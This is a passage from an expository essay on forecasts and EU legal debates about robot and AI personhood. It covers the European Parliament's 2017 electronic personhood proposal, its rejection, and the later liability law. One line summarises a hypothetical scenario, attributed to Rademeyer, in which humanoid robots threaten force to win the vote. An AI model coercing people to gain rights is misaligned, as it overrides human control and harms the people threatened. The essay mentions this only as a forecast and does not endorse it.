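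His reason was that robots in 2007 had roughly the intelligence of insects, which he thought was enormously far from human-level intelligence. He did not think more processing power would help much, because researchers were decades or more away from understanding "the architecture of intelligence".

The forecast has held for nearly 20 years, but Winfield's reason for it has held up much less well. He imagined that robots that might deserve rights would discuss art, philosophy and mathematics with us and express opinions. AI systems in 2026 do all of this, whether or not they feel anything. His claim about understanding may well have been correct, since researchers still argue about how these systems work. But he seems to have assumed that engineers would need that understanding before they could build the machines. He was writing about robots, though, and physical robots remain much further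 from human abilities than software does.

A forecast can certainly be right when the reason for it is wrong. Let H be the arrival of human-level machine intelligence by 2057 and R be human rights for robots by then. The chance of R is

P(R) = P(H) × P(R given H) + P(not H) × P(R given not H)

Winfield argues on technical grounds that P(H) is tiny. If he had put it at 1%, given rights a 50% chance if H happened, and ruled them out otherwise, his forecast for rights would have been 0.5%. If H then happened, he would have to raise that forecast to 50%, even if no legislature had acted. Someone who believed Winfield for his stated reason should therefore be much less confident in his forecast today, even though it has been right so far.

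Winfield also mentioned a second, political reason in passing. Even if robots could argue their own case eloquently, he saw "absolutely no reason to suppose that robot emancipation would be rapid". People had established the rights of man over 200 years earlier, and governments still did not respect them everywhere. If this makes P(R given H) 4% instead of 50%, the arrival of human-level AI raises the forecast only to 4%. The political reason does not depend on how clever machines are, and it explains what has happened since 2007 better than the technical one.

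Treating intelligence as a requirement for legal rights was also a mistake. A legislature can make almost anything a legal person, as New Zealand's did with a river, so the probability of machines getting rights without it was never quite zero, though full human rights are much harder to imagine for a stupid machine.

Some of Winfield's colleagues thought the subject was a distraction. In The Guardian's *Forget robot rights, experts say, use them for public safety* (2007), the roboticist Noel Sharkey called machine consciousness and rights "a bit of a fairy tale" and asked for a public debate about military and police robots instead. Winfield told The Times that he worried more about robots that were autonomous and dumb. If one of those killed somebody, he said, it might no longer be clear that the designer or operator was at fault. His concern anticipated what legislators did next better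 than anything in the horizon scan, because the European Parliament took up the idea of electronic persons while considering who pays for damage.

### A charter and a singularity

South Korea's government wanted a robot in every citizen's home by 2020, according to The Daily Beast's *Should Robots Have Rights?*, but it missed that target. In 2007, experts there were drafting an ethics code for relations between humans and robots. The Independent's *Bill of Rights for abused robots* reported that this "Robot Ethics Charter" would appear later that year and would tell people to use robots responsibly and not exploit them.

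The Independent expected the charter to be a version of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey orders unless that would cause such harm, and must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two laws. These are duties for the robot rather than rights, and even self-preservation comes after obedience. An instruction to humans not to exploit robots is closer to a right. But an ethics code does not normally let anyone sue on a robot's behalf, so the robot would still fail Stone's test. The plan therefore doesn't count as a step towards legal personhood, even on the most generous account.

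Academic writers continued to set dates. An appendix to the Sentience Institute's review of research on the moral consideration of artificial entities lists a 2015 chapter by Barfield, who argued that such entities could get serious consideration for legal personhood within "a few decades". If the European Parliament's request to the Commission counts as serious consideration, this happened in about two years.

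Leon Rademeyer (2017), in *Legal Rights for Robots by 2060?*, went further and argued that "some form of legal rights for robots is likely to become a reality". He relied on rapid technical progress and on the probability that the technological singularity would occur by 2060. The singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines improve themselves so quickly that humans can no longer follow or predict events. Rademeyer described three futures:

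- In the "zero-sum" scenario, humanoid robots threaten force to gain the vote.
- In the "animal status" scenario, which he considered plausible, the rules that apply to animals in effect govern the conduct of robots.
- In the scenario he preferred, robots have a degree of legal personhood in a society based on equal rights instead of human rights.

Rademeyer made this forecast partly through causal layered analysis, a method that examines an issue at several depths, from the headlines down to the myths behind them. Sohail Inayatullah developed the method. He and McNally also made the forecast from Hawaii, which predicted robot rights within 25 to 50 years, so the two forecasts are not fully independent.

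The legal forecast's weak point is that it depends on a date for the singularity, which is itself very uncertain. Even if the date were correct, somebody would still have to pass a statute or win a case, unless the robots simply took what they wanted, as in the first scenario. Rademeyer and Winfield reached opposite conclusions, but both made the timing of rights depend mainly on the timing of intelligence. As with Solum's trustee, events since then are evidence against that assumption.

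### Verdicts as of December 2026

| Forecast or plan | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: the law still requires a responsible human | 2019 | Right |
| Kurzweil: machine rights not yet in mainstream debate | 2019 | Probably wrong, because the debate came sooner |
| Kurzweil: claims of machine consciousness largely accepted, rights discussed but not fully recognised | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil: basic rights of machines settled | 2099 | Not yet due |
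| UK scan: calls for human rights for robots, one star out of three | 2027 to 2056 or later | Not yet due, but calls have already begun |
| Winfield: no human rights for robots | 2027 to 2057 | Not yet due; right so far, with a weakened reason |
| South Korea: robot ethics charter | 2007 | A plan for an ethics code, with no legal rights in the reported contents |
| Barfield: serious consideration of personhood | "A few decades" from 2015 | Right by 2017, on a generous reading of "serious" |
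| Rademeyer: some form of legal rights | 2060 | Not yet due |

The only developments in the table that came earlier than predicted were discussions. A debate can start with a few interested people and a journalist, but granting rights requires a legislative majority or a willing court. Forecasters who expected the debate to be decades away were too cautious, but that is no reason to think that forecasts of rights within decades are also too cautious.

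Winfield and Rademeyer could both be right. If some country lets AI systems own property and sue in 2050, those systems would have "some form of legal rights", but robots would still be a long way from having human rights.

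## The European Parliament's electronic personhood proposal, 2016–2017

The European Parliament came to the idea of electronic persons while working out who should pay when a robot hurts somebody. Its legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015. Electronic persons first appeared in the *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), written by Mady Delvaux, a centre-left member from Luxembourg, and dated 31 May. The committee approved an amended version on 12 January 2017, by 17 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). The full Parliament adopted its resolution on 16 February.

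That resolution could not make anything a person, because the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and the Parliament can only ask it for a proposal. *Do robots have rights?*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the Commission may refuse as long as it gives reasons. The Parliament asked the Commission only to look into electronic personhood, along with several other ideas, and the Commission later rejected it.

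### The liability problem

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) opens with recitals, the lettered reasons that come before the requests. In recitals AB to AI the Parliament argued roughly as follows:

1. The more a robot decides for itself, the less it is a simple tool of its manufacturer, owner or user.
2. Existing law cannot hold the robot itself liable. It can hold humans liable if they could have foreseen and avoided the harm, and in some cases it makes them pay without fault.
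3. An EU directive of 1985 makes manufacturers liable for defective products. The victim need not prove negligence, but does have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them.
4. A robot that learns from its own experience may do something that nobody could have foreseen, even though it had no manufacturing defect. The victim may then be unable to find anybody who has to pay.

The Parliament saw a similar gap in contract law, because some machines can choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and conclude contracts. But the law could treat the machines' owners as the parties to these contracts, as with Freitas's supermarket computers.

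The fourth step is weaker than it looks because strict liability does not depend on anyone foreseeing the harm, and the Parliament acknowledged in recital AD that manufacturers, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. A legislature could make the owner of a learning robot pay for any harm it does, as the owner of the tame wolf must, without making the robot a person. The Parliament's argument about the 1985 directive was stronger, since it is hard to say whether a robot that learned something dangerous after leaving the factory was ever defective.

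### The six options in paragraph 59

In paragraph 59 the Parliament asked the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" when it assessed the impact of a future law, and gave six examples:

- (a) Compulsory insurance. Producers or owners of certain kinds of robot would have to insure against the damage their robots might cause, as car owners do.
- (b) A compensation fund, which would pay when insurance did not.
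- (c) Limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into the fund, or who jointly took out insurance.
- (d) A choice between one fund for all smart robots and a separate fund for each category, and between a single fee at the time of sale and regular payments.
- (e) A public register. Each robot would have a number, and anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the contributors and the limits on liability for property damage.
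- (f) Electronic personhood. "In the long run", at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become electronic persons who are responsible for paying for the damage they cause.

The Parliament did not give these options equal support. The annex containing its recommendations for the content of the new law calls for compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund but never mentions electronic persons. The annex also includes a code of conduct for research, under which humans, not robots, are the responsible agents. In paragraph 56, the Parliament noted that, at least for now, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

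It is also unclear whether an AI agent running on rented servers could have become an electronic person. The Parliament's suggested definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", and most of the resolution's examples are machines such as cars, drones and surgical robots.

### Who pays when a care robot injures a patient

In an invented case, a nursing home buys a robot that helps patients out of bed and learns from every lift. After six months it has learned to lift faster, because most patients seem to prefer that. It lifts one patient, Elena, too fast, and she falls and breaks her hip. Her treatment and care cost €200,000, and the fall destroys her €2,000 hearing aid. Nobody was careless, and the robot worked properly when it left the factory.

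With insurance plus a fund, if the law also makes the nursing home strictly liable, Elena has to prove only that she was hurt and that the robot caused it. She claims against the home, and its insurer pays. If the home has let its policy lapse, the fund pays instead. The money comes from premiums and contributions paid by manufacturers, owners and users, who will probably recover it through the price of robots and nursing care.

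Suppose the home has no insurance and the fund can pay only €150,000 towards the hip. In paragraph 52, the Parliament asked that no future law restrict compensation for harm other than property damage merely because a non-human caused it. The home would therefore still owe Elena the remaining €50,000. Limited liability under option (c) could reduce only her compensation for the hearing aid, which is property.

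Under electronic personhood, Elena sues the robot. The court orders it to pay her €200,000, but the robot owns nothing. If the law has also released the nursing home from liability, Elena is worse off than under ordinary strict liability. CMS makes a similar point, that suing a robot is only worthwhile if insurance covers the damage. If the robot is insured, Elena gets her €200,000, but from the same insurer and the same premiums as before. CMS also raises the possibility that robots could earn money for their work and pay the premiums themselves, but in this case the nursing home would be paying the robot.

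Electronic personhood therefore changes whom Elena sues but adds no money to pay her. It might still help if several systems from different companies had acted together and nobody could tell which was at fault. It might also help if a robot had no owner, like Leibo and colleagues' program that keeps running after its owner dies, but a robot in a nursing home has an owner who is easy to find.

### How the wording changed

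Delvaux's draft went further than the text the Parliament adopted. The committee made nearly all the changes that matter for electronic persons, and they appear in Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee tabled on 27 January.

| Point | Draft, May 2016 | Committee report and resolution, January and February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
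| Timing of the new status | None given | "In the long run" |
| Content of the status | "Specific rights and obligations", including a duty to pay for damage | Responsibility for paying for damage |
| Use when robots act independently | "Applying electronic personality" | "Possibly applying electronic personality" |
| Effect of a robot's autonomy | Lowers the responsibility of other parties | Raises the responsibility of the robot's trainer |
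| Who is responsible for now | Not stated | A human |
| Main liability rule | Strict liability | The Commission should choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach" |
| Robots' earnings | Could go into the compensation fund | No mention |

The removal of "specific rights" from the final text matters most for the history of machine rights. The electronic person that remains has one duty and no listed rights, so it fails Stone's test and resembles the ships that maritime courts can seize and sell. It would presumably need to be able to own something in order to pay, but the Parliament did not say so.

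The last row of the table concerns option (b), where Delvaux's draft suggested that the fund should also handle "investments, donations or payments made to smart autonomous robots for their services". The committee deleted this but left the first half of the sentence, so option (b) of the resolution has a "not only" with no "but also". Only the deleted words would have given an electronic person an income. Anyone who wanted the status to work would have had to restore them or rely on insurance.

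The committee also reversed the draft's position on responsibility. Delvaux had written that the greater a robot's autonomy, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". Under that rule, the nursing home would owe Elena less as its robot learned more, and nobody would pay the rest unless the robot had money of its own. Paragraph 56 of the final text instead gives the trainer more responsibility the more autonomous the robot is and the longer its training lasted.

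Some of the recitals became more cautious too. In the draft, Delvaux called it "more and more urgent" to decide whether robots should have a legal status, and asked whether the law should regard them as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects. The committee kept a general question about whether to create a new category, but dropped the claim of urgency and the list of options. It also removed a remark that Asimov's laws apply to designers and users until robots become self-aware, "if ever". That remark was the closest the draft came to justifying personhood by a quality of the robots themselves, and without it the only remaining argument was about liability.

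The full Parliament then kept the wording of option (f) but removed a seventh option, on collective claims by consumers, and a suggestion that governments discuss a general basic income.

### The debate and the vote

Several members had tried to remove the new status in the debate on 15 February. The European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017), the Hungarian edition of the verbatim record, gives their speeches in the original languages. Marijana Petir, a Croatian member who had tabled amendments against the status, argued that it would let manufacturers and owners escape responsibility. Gilles Lebreton, a French nationalist, agreed and thought powerful lobbies would be delighted. He would have accepted compulsory insurance and a guarantee fund. Elena's case suggests that they were right to worry about a status that replaces human liability. But the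 Parliament had not asked for such a status, and paragraph 56 favoured keeping human liability.

Others objected to the word "person". Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, called electronic persons "pure science fiction". Jiří Pospíšil, also Czech, said that European law had recognised natural and juridical persons for two thousand years and that adding another kind would be revolutionary. This objection is less convincing, because an electronic person could be a new type of juridical person, and legislatures occasionally create new types. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Social Democrat, reminded the chamber that companies already have legal personality.

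Regner was replying to Arne Gericke, a German member who had compared the report to a cheap pulp novel, and asked whether he had actually read it. Gericke had read out a sentence about creating a legal status for robots, which he said came from paragraph 56. In the text before Parliament, paragraph 56 made a human responsible. The sentence he read resembled option (f), but without "in the long run" and the request to explore the idea.

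The amendments failed. Therese Comodini Cachia, who handled the report for the centre-right EPP, the Parliament's largest group, probably contributed to their defeat by treating the question as one of liability. In the EPP Group's *AI* (2017), a statement on the day of the vote, she said that robots "are not humans and never will be", but also that "the various legal possibilities need to be explored". Members who disliked the idea of electronic persons could still vote to have the Commission study it.

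Metaculus had a forecasting question on the final vote, for which published counts conflict. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, on its legislative observatory, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. Agence Europe's same-day report, *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017), gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, as does CMS. On either count, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one. *Delvaux report adopted*, from the bioethics site Genethique, gives a much closer result of 313 to 285, with 20 abstentions. This may be the count for one disputed passage, since Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's work, lists 27 roll calls on parts of the text as well as the one on the whole text.

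None of these counts measures support for robot personhood, because members were voting on a package that included a robot register, rules for testing self-driving cars and access to software updates for people with robotic prostheses. According to Agence Europe, Delvaux tweeted that she was disappointed by a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate". In the chamber she had pleaded for a debate on basic income, which the majority then struck out.

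### What Delvaux wanted

Delvaux said at the end of the debate that her report only asked the Commission to examine the consequences of every legal solution under discussion, and did not call for giving robots legal personality. She was surprised that a parliament would refuse to discuss ideas that people were already publishing in books.

She repeated this in April 2018, after 162 experts had criticised the idea in an open letter to the Commission. Hansens reports in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that she personally favoured a risk-based approach over any legal status. This "risk management approach", described in paragraphs 53 and 55, places liability on whoever is best able to prevent or limit the harm. In Elena's case that might be the nursing home, if its staff could have capped the robot's lifting speed, or the manufacturer, if only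 a software update could have done so.

The documents mostly support Delvaux, though she had a motive to play down her proposal when it came under attack. She had said the same in the chamber more than a year before the letter. Her 2016 draft listed electronic persons as only one of the solutions for the Commission to explore, and the annex with her recommendations for the new law left them out. Her preference for the risk-based approach is harder to find in the draft, which made strict liability the rule. She may have changed her mind, or accepted a compromise and come to like it.

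Her critics had some reason to be suspicious, though. The draft mentioned electronic persons with rights and called the question of robots' legal status urgent, which suggests she was at least tempted by the idea.

### The headlines

Many people heard about the proposal through news reports that left out the qualifications. Future Timeline's *EU considers "electronic personhood" for robots* (2017) has an accurate title, but its text reported that the committee had voted to create a robot "bill of rights". The Charter on Robotics in the committee's report consists of codes of conduct for engineers and ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. Under the charter, designers should build kill switches into robots. The only rights in it belong to humans, such as a user's right to expect a robot to perform the tasks it was designed for.

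A January news story, MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status*, reported that the committee had backed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations". Those words come from the May 2016 draft, and the committee had removed them. The reporter may have had only the draft, since the committee did not table its amended text until two weeks after the vote. After the plenary vote, Genethique wrote that members had voted to create a "legal identity" for robots.

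Other coverage was much closer to the text. A week before the vote, *Civil law rules on robotics* (Manko, 2017), from the Parliament's own research service, summarized the report as a call for a robot register, an EU agency and principles of civil liability. EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) led with liability rules. Some outlets focused on a different story, judging by the headlines listed in European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence*. EurActiv, for example, wrote about "free cash" for people who lose their jobs to robots.

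Post & Parcel, a trade publication for the delivery industry, published one of the most careful accounts of electronic personhood. *MEPs vote for EU-wide robotics rules* quoted the official statement, in which members asked the Commission "to consider" a specific legal status for robots "in the long run".

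## How the European Union turned electronic personhood down, 2017–2026

The Parliament's legal affairs committee had received expert advice against electronic personhood months before the vote. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study the committee had commissioned, Nathalie Nevejans (2016) called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, was commenting on Delvaux's draft. She later organised the best-known protest against the idea.

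### Nevejans's dilemma

Nevejans saw two ways an electronic person could act in law. A human might act on the robot's behalf, as directors do for a company. The electronic person would then be a legal fiction, and she thought it absurd to build such an elaborate mechanism for so little result. Or the robot might act by itself, which she considered impossible for a machine without consciousness, feelings or a will. She doubted that anyone could foresee this happening within 10 to 15 years, the period the draft's proposed law would cover.

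The first half of this argument would also count against companies whose single owner is the only director. Such a company is a fiction with a human behind it, yet people often set one up to protect the family home from business debts. An electronic person might be useful for a similar reason, but this protection also worried critics, who expected manufacturers to use it to avoid liability.

Nevejans also asked which rights would come with the status. She wrote that a robot might refuse to cross dangerous ground, a farm robot might demand leave, and a care robot might want a salary before looking after an elderly patient. This was a reasonable worry about the draft but not a good objection to legal personality in general, which need not include such rights.

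Nevejans preferred to compensate victims through insurance, perhaps combined with a fund, and wanted only humans to be liable. The law firm Pinsent Masons later pointed out that the Parliament had kept its recommendation on electronic personhood even though its own study dismissed the idea. But by then the committee had deleted several things that Nevejans had criticised, including rights for robots. She may have persuaded some members, or they may have had the same doubts already.

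### The Commission's reply and the first objections

Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, answered for the Commission in the debate on 15 February 2017 and did not mention electronic persons. His speech is in the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), the Polish edition of the debate record. He listed EU laws that already applied to robots, such as those on machinery and product safety, and said the Commission was consulting on liability for autonomous systems and evaluating the 1985 directive on defective products. He said the issues needed "broader consultation and an in-depth analysis" before the Commission could decide whether to legislate.

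The Commission also sent the Parliament a formal reply, which Parltrack lists as document SP(2017)310. No proposal for electronic persons followed.

COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU, took part in the consultations. It argued that responsibility requires a capacity for freedom, and that freedom is more than autonomy. It also worried that a robot with legal personality might acquire rights and duties in other areas of law, and it thought that existing rules, which hold humans ultimately liable, already worked.

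The argument about freedom is hard to reconcile with company law, because courts routinely hold companies responsible without asking whether they are free in the bishops' sense. COMECE could reply that free humans direct companies, which would bring its position close to Nevejans's.

COMECE also opposed applying animal law to robots, because this would move robots towards "the living". The bishops thus shared Lehman-Wilzig's assumption that treating robots as animals would raise the status of robots, but they feared that result.

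The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, had a more practical objection. It adopted its opinion on AI on 31 May 2017 (EESC, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). In a later position paper, the EESC (2019) warned that legal personality would weaken the preventive effect of liability law and create moral hazard, where people take more risks because somebody else bears the cost. A manufacturer has less reason to pay for another month of safety tests if it knows the robot will be liable. This objection holds whatever robots turn out to be like, but only if the robot's liability replaces the manufacturer's.

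### The open letter

In early 2018 the Commission was drafting its first AI strategy. Nevejans feared that the strategy "could include a legal personality for autonomous robots", as she explained in her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*. She modelled her protest on an open letter by Elon Musk. A signatory writing about the campaign on the RENFORCE Blog (2018) dates her text to March. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) gives 5 April as the date on the letter and counts 156 signatories. Other accounts give 162, probably because people could keep signing.

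Cuddy reports in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* that the signatories called the new status "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and opposed it on technical and legal grounds.

The signatories objected on technical grounds to the Parliament's "overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", as quoted by Gizmodo. They thought the Parliament had misunderstood what it means for a robot to learn or to be unpredictable, and they blamed science fiction and "a few recent sensational press announcements". They may have been thinking of the robot Sophia, which Saudi Arabia had declared a citizen less than six months earlier. They also rejected the claim that nobody could prove liability when a learning machine caused harm.

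The signatories were right about the robots of 2018, but AI systems have since become far more capable, so this part of the letter is dated. The point about liability holds up better, because greater capability would not obviously make a machine legally responsible for its decisions. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who did not sign, told Gizmodo that her questioner's cat makes autonomous decisions too, "but we do not hold the cat legally responsible".

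The legal argument was that none of three existing models could supply a robot's legal status:

- **Natural person.** The robot would hold human rights, such as the rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, and this would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European human rights convention.
- **Company.** A company has humans behind it who represent and direct it, and a robot does not.
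- **Trust.** The signatories objected that trusts are complicated, would not settle who is liable, and would still need a human trustee.

The first of these arguments is against giving robots human rights, which the Parliament had not asked for, since its resolution listed no rights. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that the argument was "circular and nonsensical", because it amounts to saying that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. He agreed with the signatories that robots at the time had no moral standing, but did not want to rule out rights for later ones.

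The objection to the company model is more serious, but it depends on how a legislature designed the status. A statute could require every electronic person to have a human representative, much as New Zealand's statute provides for people to speak for the Whanganui River. In her study, Nevejans had considered legal personhood for a robot with a human acting for it and found it pointless. In the letter, which she wrote, she treats the absence of a human as a fact about robots, but a legislature would decide whether to require one.

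The list of models also omits some, such as the *peculium* of Roman law, which Pagallo (2018) pointed to in *Apples, oranges, robots*. This was a sum of money or property that a master let a slave manage. People who traded with the slave could claim against that sum, but the master could lose no more than it contained. In a modern version, a shop might give a purchasing program €10,000 to trade with. If the program ordered €30,000 of stock by mistake, the supplier could recover no more than €10,000. The program would not have to be a legal person, since the slave was not one either. Pagallo thought both sides were confusing personhood with the ability to make binding deals for somebody else. He argued that whether robots should have that ability was an empirical question, which governments could test on a small scale, as Japan does in special zones.

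### Was the letter aimed at the wrong target?

Others backed Delvaux's reply that the Parliament had only asked for a study. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* describes the Parliament's report as exploring ways to deal with robot liability, without suggesting that personhood was the best one. Pagallo quoted the resolution's words "explore, analyse and consider".

This is a fair correction to the signatories' description of the Parliament's position, and it applies even more to some of the coverage. Gizmodo, for instance, wrote of "a proposed EU law", which did not exist. The letter still had a purpose, because Nevejans addressed it to the Commission, which was deciding what to do next, and opponents of a policy usually have the best chance of stopping it while officials are still considering it.

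The letter probably did not change the outcome, since Moedas had already passed over electronic personhood 14 months before the Commission announced its strategy. The announcement came on 25 April 2018, 20 days after the letter's date, and Pagallo noticed that it did not mention electronic personhood. The Commission instead promised guidance on how the 1985 directive applied to new technology, and in May it appointed a group of experts on liability.

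### The expert group's answer

The group gave the clearest official answer to the Parliament's request. Its November 2019 report found that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for liability purposes. The group argued that harm from even a fully autonomous system generally comes from risks that the law can attribute to existing persons, human or corporate. Where the law cannot do so, the group preferred new laws directed at existing persons over the creation of a new kind of legal person.

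The group also explained why a liable machine would need money. Suppose the nursing home's robot is an electronic person with €100,000 of its own, and Elena, whose injuries cost €200,000, wins her case. If nobody else has to pay, the robot's funds cap her compensation at half of what she is owed. Her lawyer would then try to recover the rest from the people or companies behind the robot, as creditors sometimes do when a company has no assets, and the court would again have to decide which of them is responsible. To avoid this, the robot would have to be able to acquire more assets, and legislators would first have to settle how a robot owns things and makes contracts.

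The experts recommended two levels of liability instead of personhood, as Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) summarise in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Operators of technology that poses a serious risk to others, such as vehicles in public spaces, would be strictly liable and might have to carry insurance. Users of other technology would be liable only if they had been careless in choosing, running or maintaining it. Manufacturers would remain liable for defects, including some that appeared after the sale.

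Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'* predicted that the Commission "may well turn a deaf ear" to the Parliament's call. This was correct, although by then it was fairly easy to predict.

Bertolini and Episcopo, two Italian legal scholars, thought the group had gone too far in ruling out personhood for every kind of machine. They agreed that machines are objects and that the group's answer was probably right for many applications. But they thought a legislature might find personhood useful for some machines, as it does for companies.

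Bertolini and Episcopo illustrated the problem with a self-driving car. After a crash, the manufacturer, the company that runs the service, the owner and the driver might all share responsibility, so the victim has to work out whom to sue and may pick the weakest of them. Under their alternative, the car would be a registered legal person with a minimum amount of capital and possibly insurance. The victim would sue the car, and the firms that built and ran it would own shares in it, receiving its earnings and bearing its losses in proportion.

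This meets the group's point about assets, at least up to the amount of the capital and insurance. But the car itself may not have to be the person. An ordinary company could own the car, hold the insurance and issue the shares, and a law could oblige the firms to set one up. A legislature could also make one existing party, such as the manufacturer, the one victims always sue first. Bertolini and Episcopo themselves say that reform should mainly aim to give victims a single party to sue, and personhood is only one way to do this.

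They also accused the group of adopting "a strict ontological perspective", meaning it looked at what machines are instead of what personhood might do. This seems unfair, because although the group mentioned ethical issues, its main argument was about funds, caps and lawsuits. It also limited its finding to liability and took no position on questions of company law, such as whether an AI system could sit on a board.

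### The Parliament changes its mind

On 20 October 2020 the Parliament adopted new resolutions on AI, including one on civil liability that passed by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions. In it, members declared that it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because harm from such systems is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. In an attached draft law they went further, proposing that any reform should start by making clear that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

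In its resolution on intellectual property, adopted the same day, the Parliament considered it inappropriate to give AI legal personality and expressed concern about the effect on incentives for human creators. This argument is separate from the one about liability. Someone could oppose letting an AI system own copyright and still think it should be able to pay for damage, but the Parliament now rejected both ideas.

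The European Parliament had reversed its position, though less sharply than the wording suggests. In 2017 it had asked whether electronic persons might be worth creating in the long run, and in 2020 it accepted the answer from the Commission's experts. Many of its members had also changed after the 2019 election.

The members were still interested in the more conventional options in paragraph 59. They asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property.

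### What the EU enacted instead

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on providers, who develop or commission AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them professionally. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent staff to supervise it. By definition, a provider or deployer is a human being, a company or a public body, so an AI system cannot be either. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

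The revised Product Liability Directive, not the AI Act, governs compensation for victims. The EU adopted it in October 2024 to replace the 1985 directive, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws that put it into effect. The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date, and the old rules still apply to earlier products.

The revised directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, with an exception for free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. It also directly addresses the argument with which the Parliament began in 2017, that a robot might learn something dangerous after leaving the factory. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it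 causes.

If Elena's robot reached the market after 9 December 2026, she could therefore sue its manufacturer over the way it had learned to lift. The court could order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology made it excessively difficult to prove a defect, or its link to her fall, she might have to show only that the defect or link was likely, and the manufacturer would then have to rebut this. If the manufacturer were outside the EU, she could sue the importer. She could also claim for her hearing aid, since it was private property.

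She could still lose, because manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. This leaves part of the original gap open, and that part may be significant for an AI system whose behaviour surprises even specialists.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped with a different kind of claim, for carelessness. To win such a claim against the nursing home, Elena would normally have to prove under national law that the home was at fault and that its fault caused her injury. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had led to what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would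 withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Elena's claim against the home would therefore depend on the country where she was injured. The withdrawal did not revive electronic personhood, since the defendants under the proposal would also have been people and companies.

The options that the Parliament listed in 2017 have had quite different fates:

| Option in paragraph 59 | Position in December 2026 |
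|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | No general EU duty for robots or AI; the Parliament asked again in 2020 |
| Compensation fund, general or by category | No EU fund; countries may set up schemes for victims who cannot recover from anyone |
| Limited liability for those who pay into a fund | Not adopted |
| Public register with a number for each robot | An EU database of high-risk AI systems under the AI Act, without details of funds or liability limits |
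| Electronic personhood | Rejected by the expert group in 2019 and the Parliament in 2020 |

Insurance and a fund would have helped Elena most, and both had far more support than electronic personhood. The EU has not adopted either for robots in general, and has mostly extended a law it already had. Since it also left out these milder measures from the same list, the failure of electronic personhood is weaker evidence of hostility to machine persons than it seems.

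### How long the idea lasted

Electronic personhood was a real possibility in the Parliament for less than four and a half years, from Delvaux's draft of 31 May 2016 to the resolutions of October 2020. It was probably never one in the Commission, which did not propose it at any stage. The 2017 resolution did succeed as a request for study, because the Commission's experts considered the idea and responded within three years.

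In June 2016, Patrick Schwarzkopf, who ran the robotics department of the German engineering association VDMA, told reporters that a legal framework with electronic persons "could happen in 50 years but not in 10 years" (Fortune, 2016). No such framework existed when the ten years ended in June 2026, so he was right about the 10-year part, the only part that can be scored. His 50-year claim was weak, since he said only that a framework "could happen" by then.

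Nevejans's doubt about the next 10 to 15 years has also held so far, with the longer period ending in 2031. She argued that a machine cannot act in law without a human "pulling its strings". Software agents that negotiate and buy things have made this less convincing as a claim about technology, though it remains true of the law. Schwarzkopf objected that electronic persons would be "very bureaucratic" and would hold back robotics. His objection does not depend on what robots are, and it is closer to the expert group's, which was that a new kind of person would create legal work without making it easier to compensate anybody.

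## Robot citizens and robot officials, 2010–2026

A few other governments announced a status for robots while the European institutions spent years studying one. A Japanese city entered a robot seal in a family register in 2010. Saudi Arabia declared the humanoid robot Sophia a citizen in October 2017, a Tokyo ward made a chatbot a resident ten days later, and Albania's prime minister presented an AI "minister" in September 2025. To score such events, a forecaster has to check who signed what, whether they had the authority to sign it, and what the machine could do afterwards that it couldn't do before.

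### A seal in the family register and a seven-year-old chatbot

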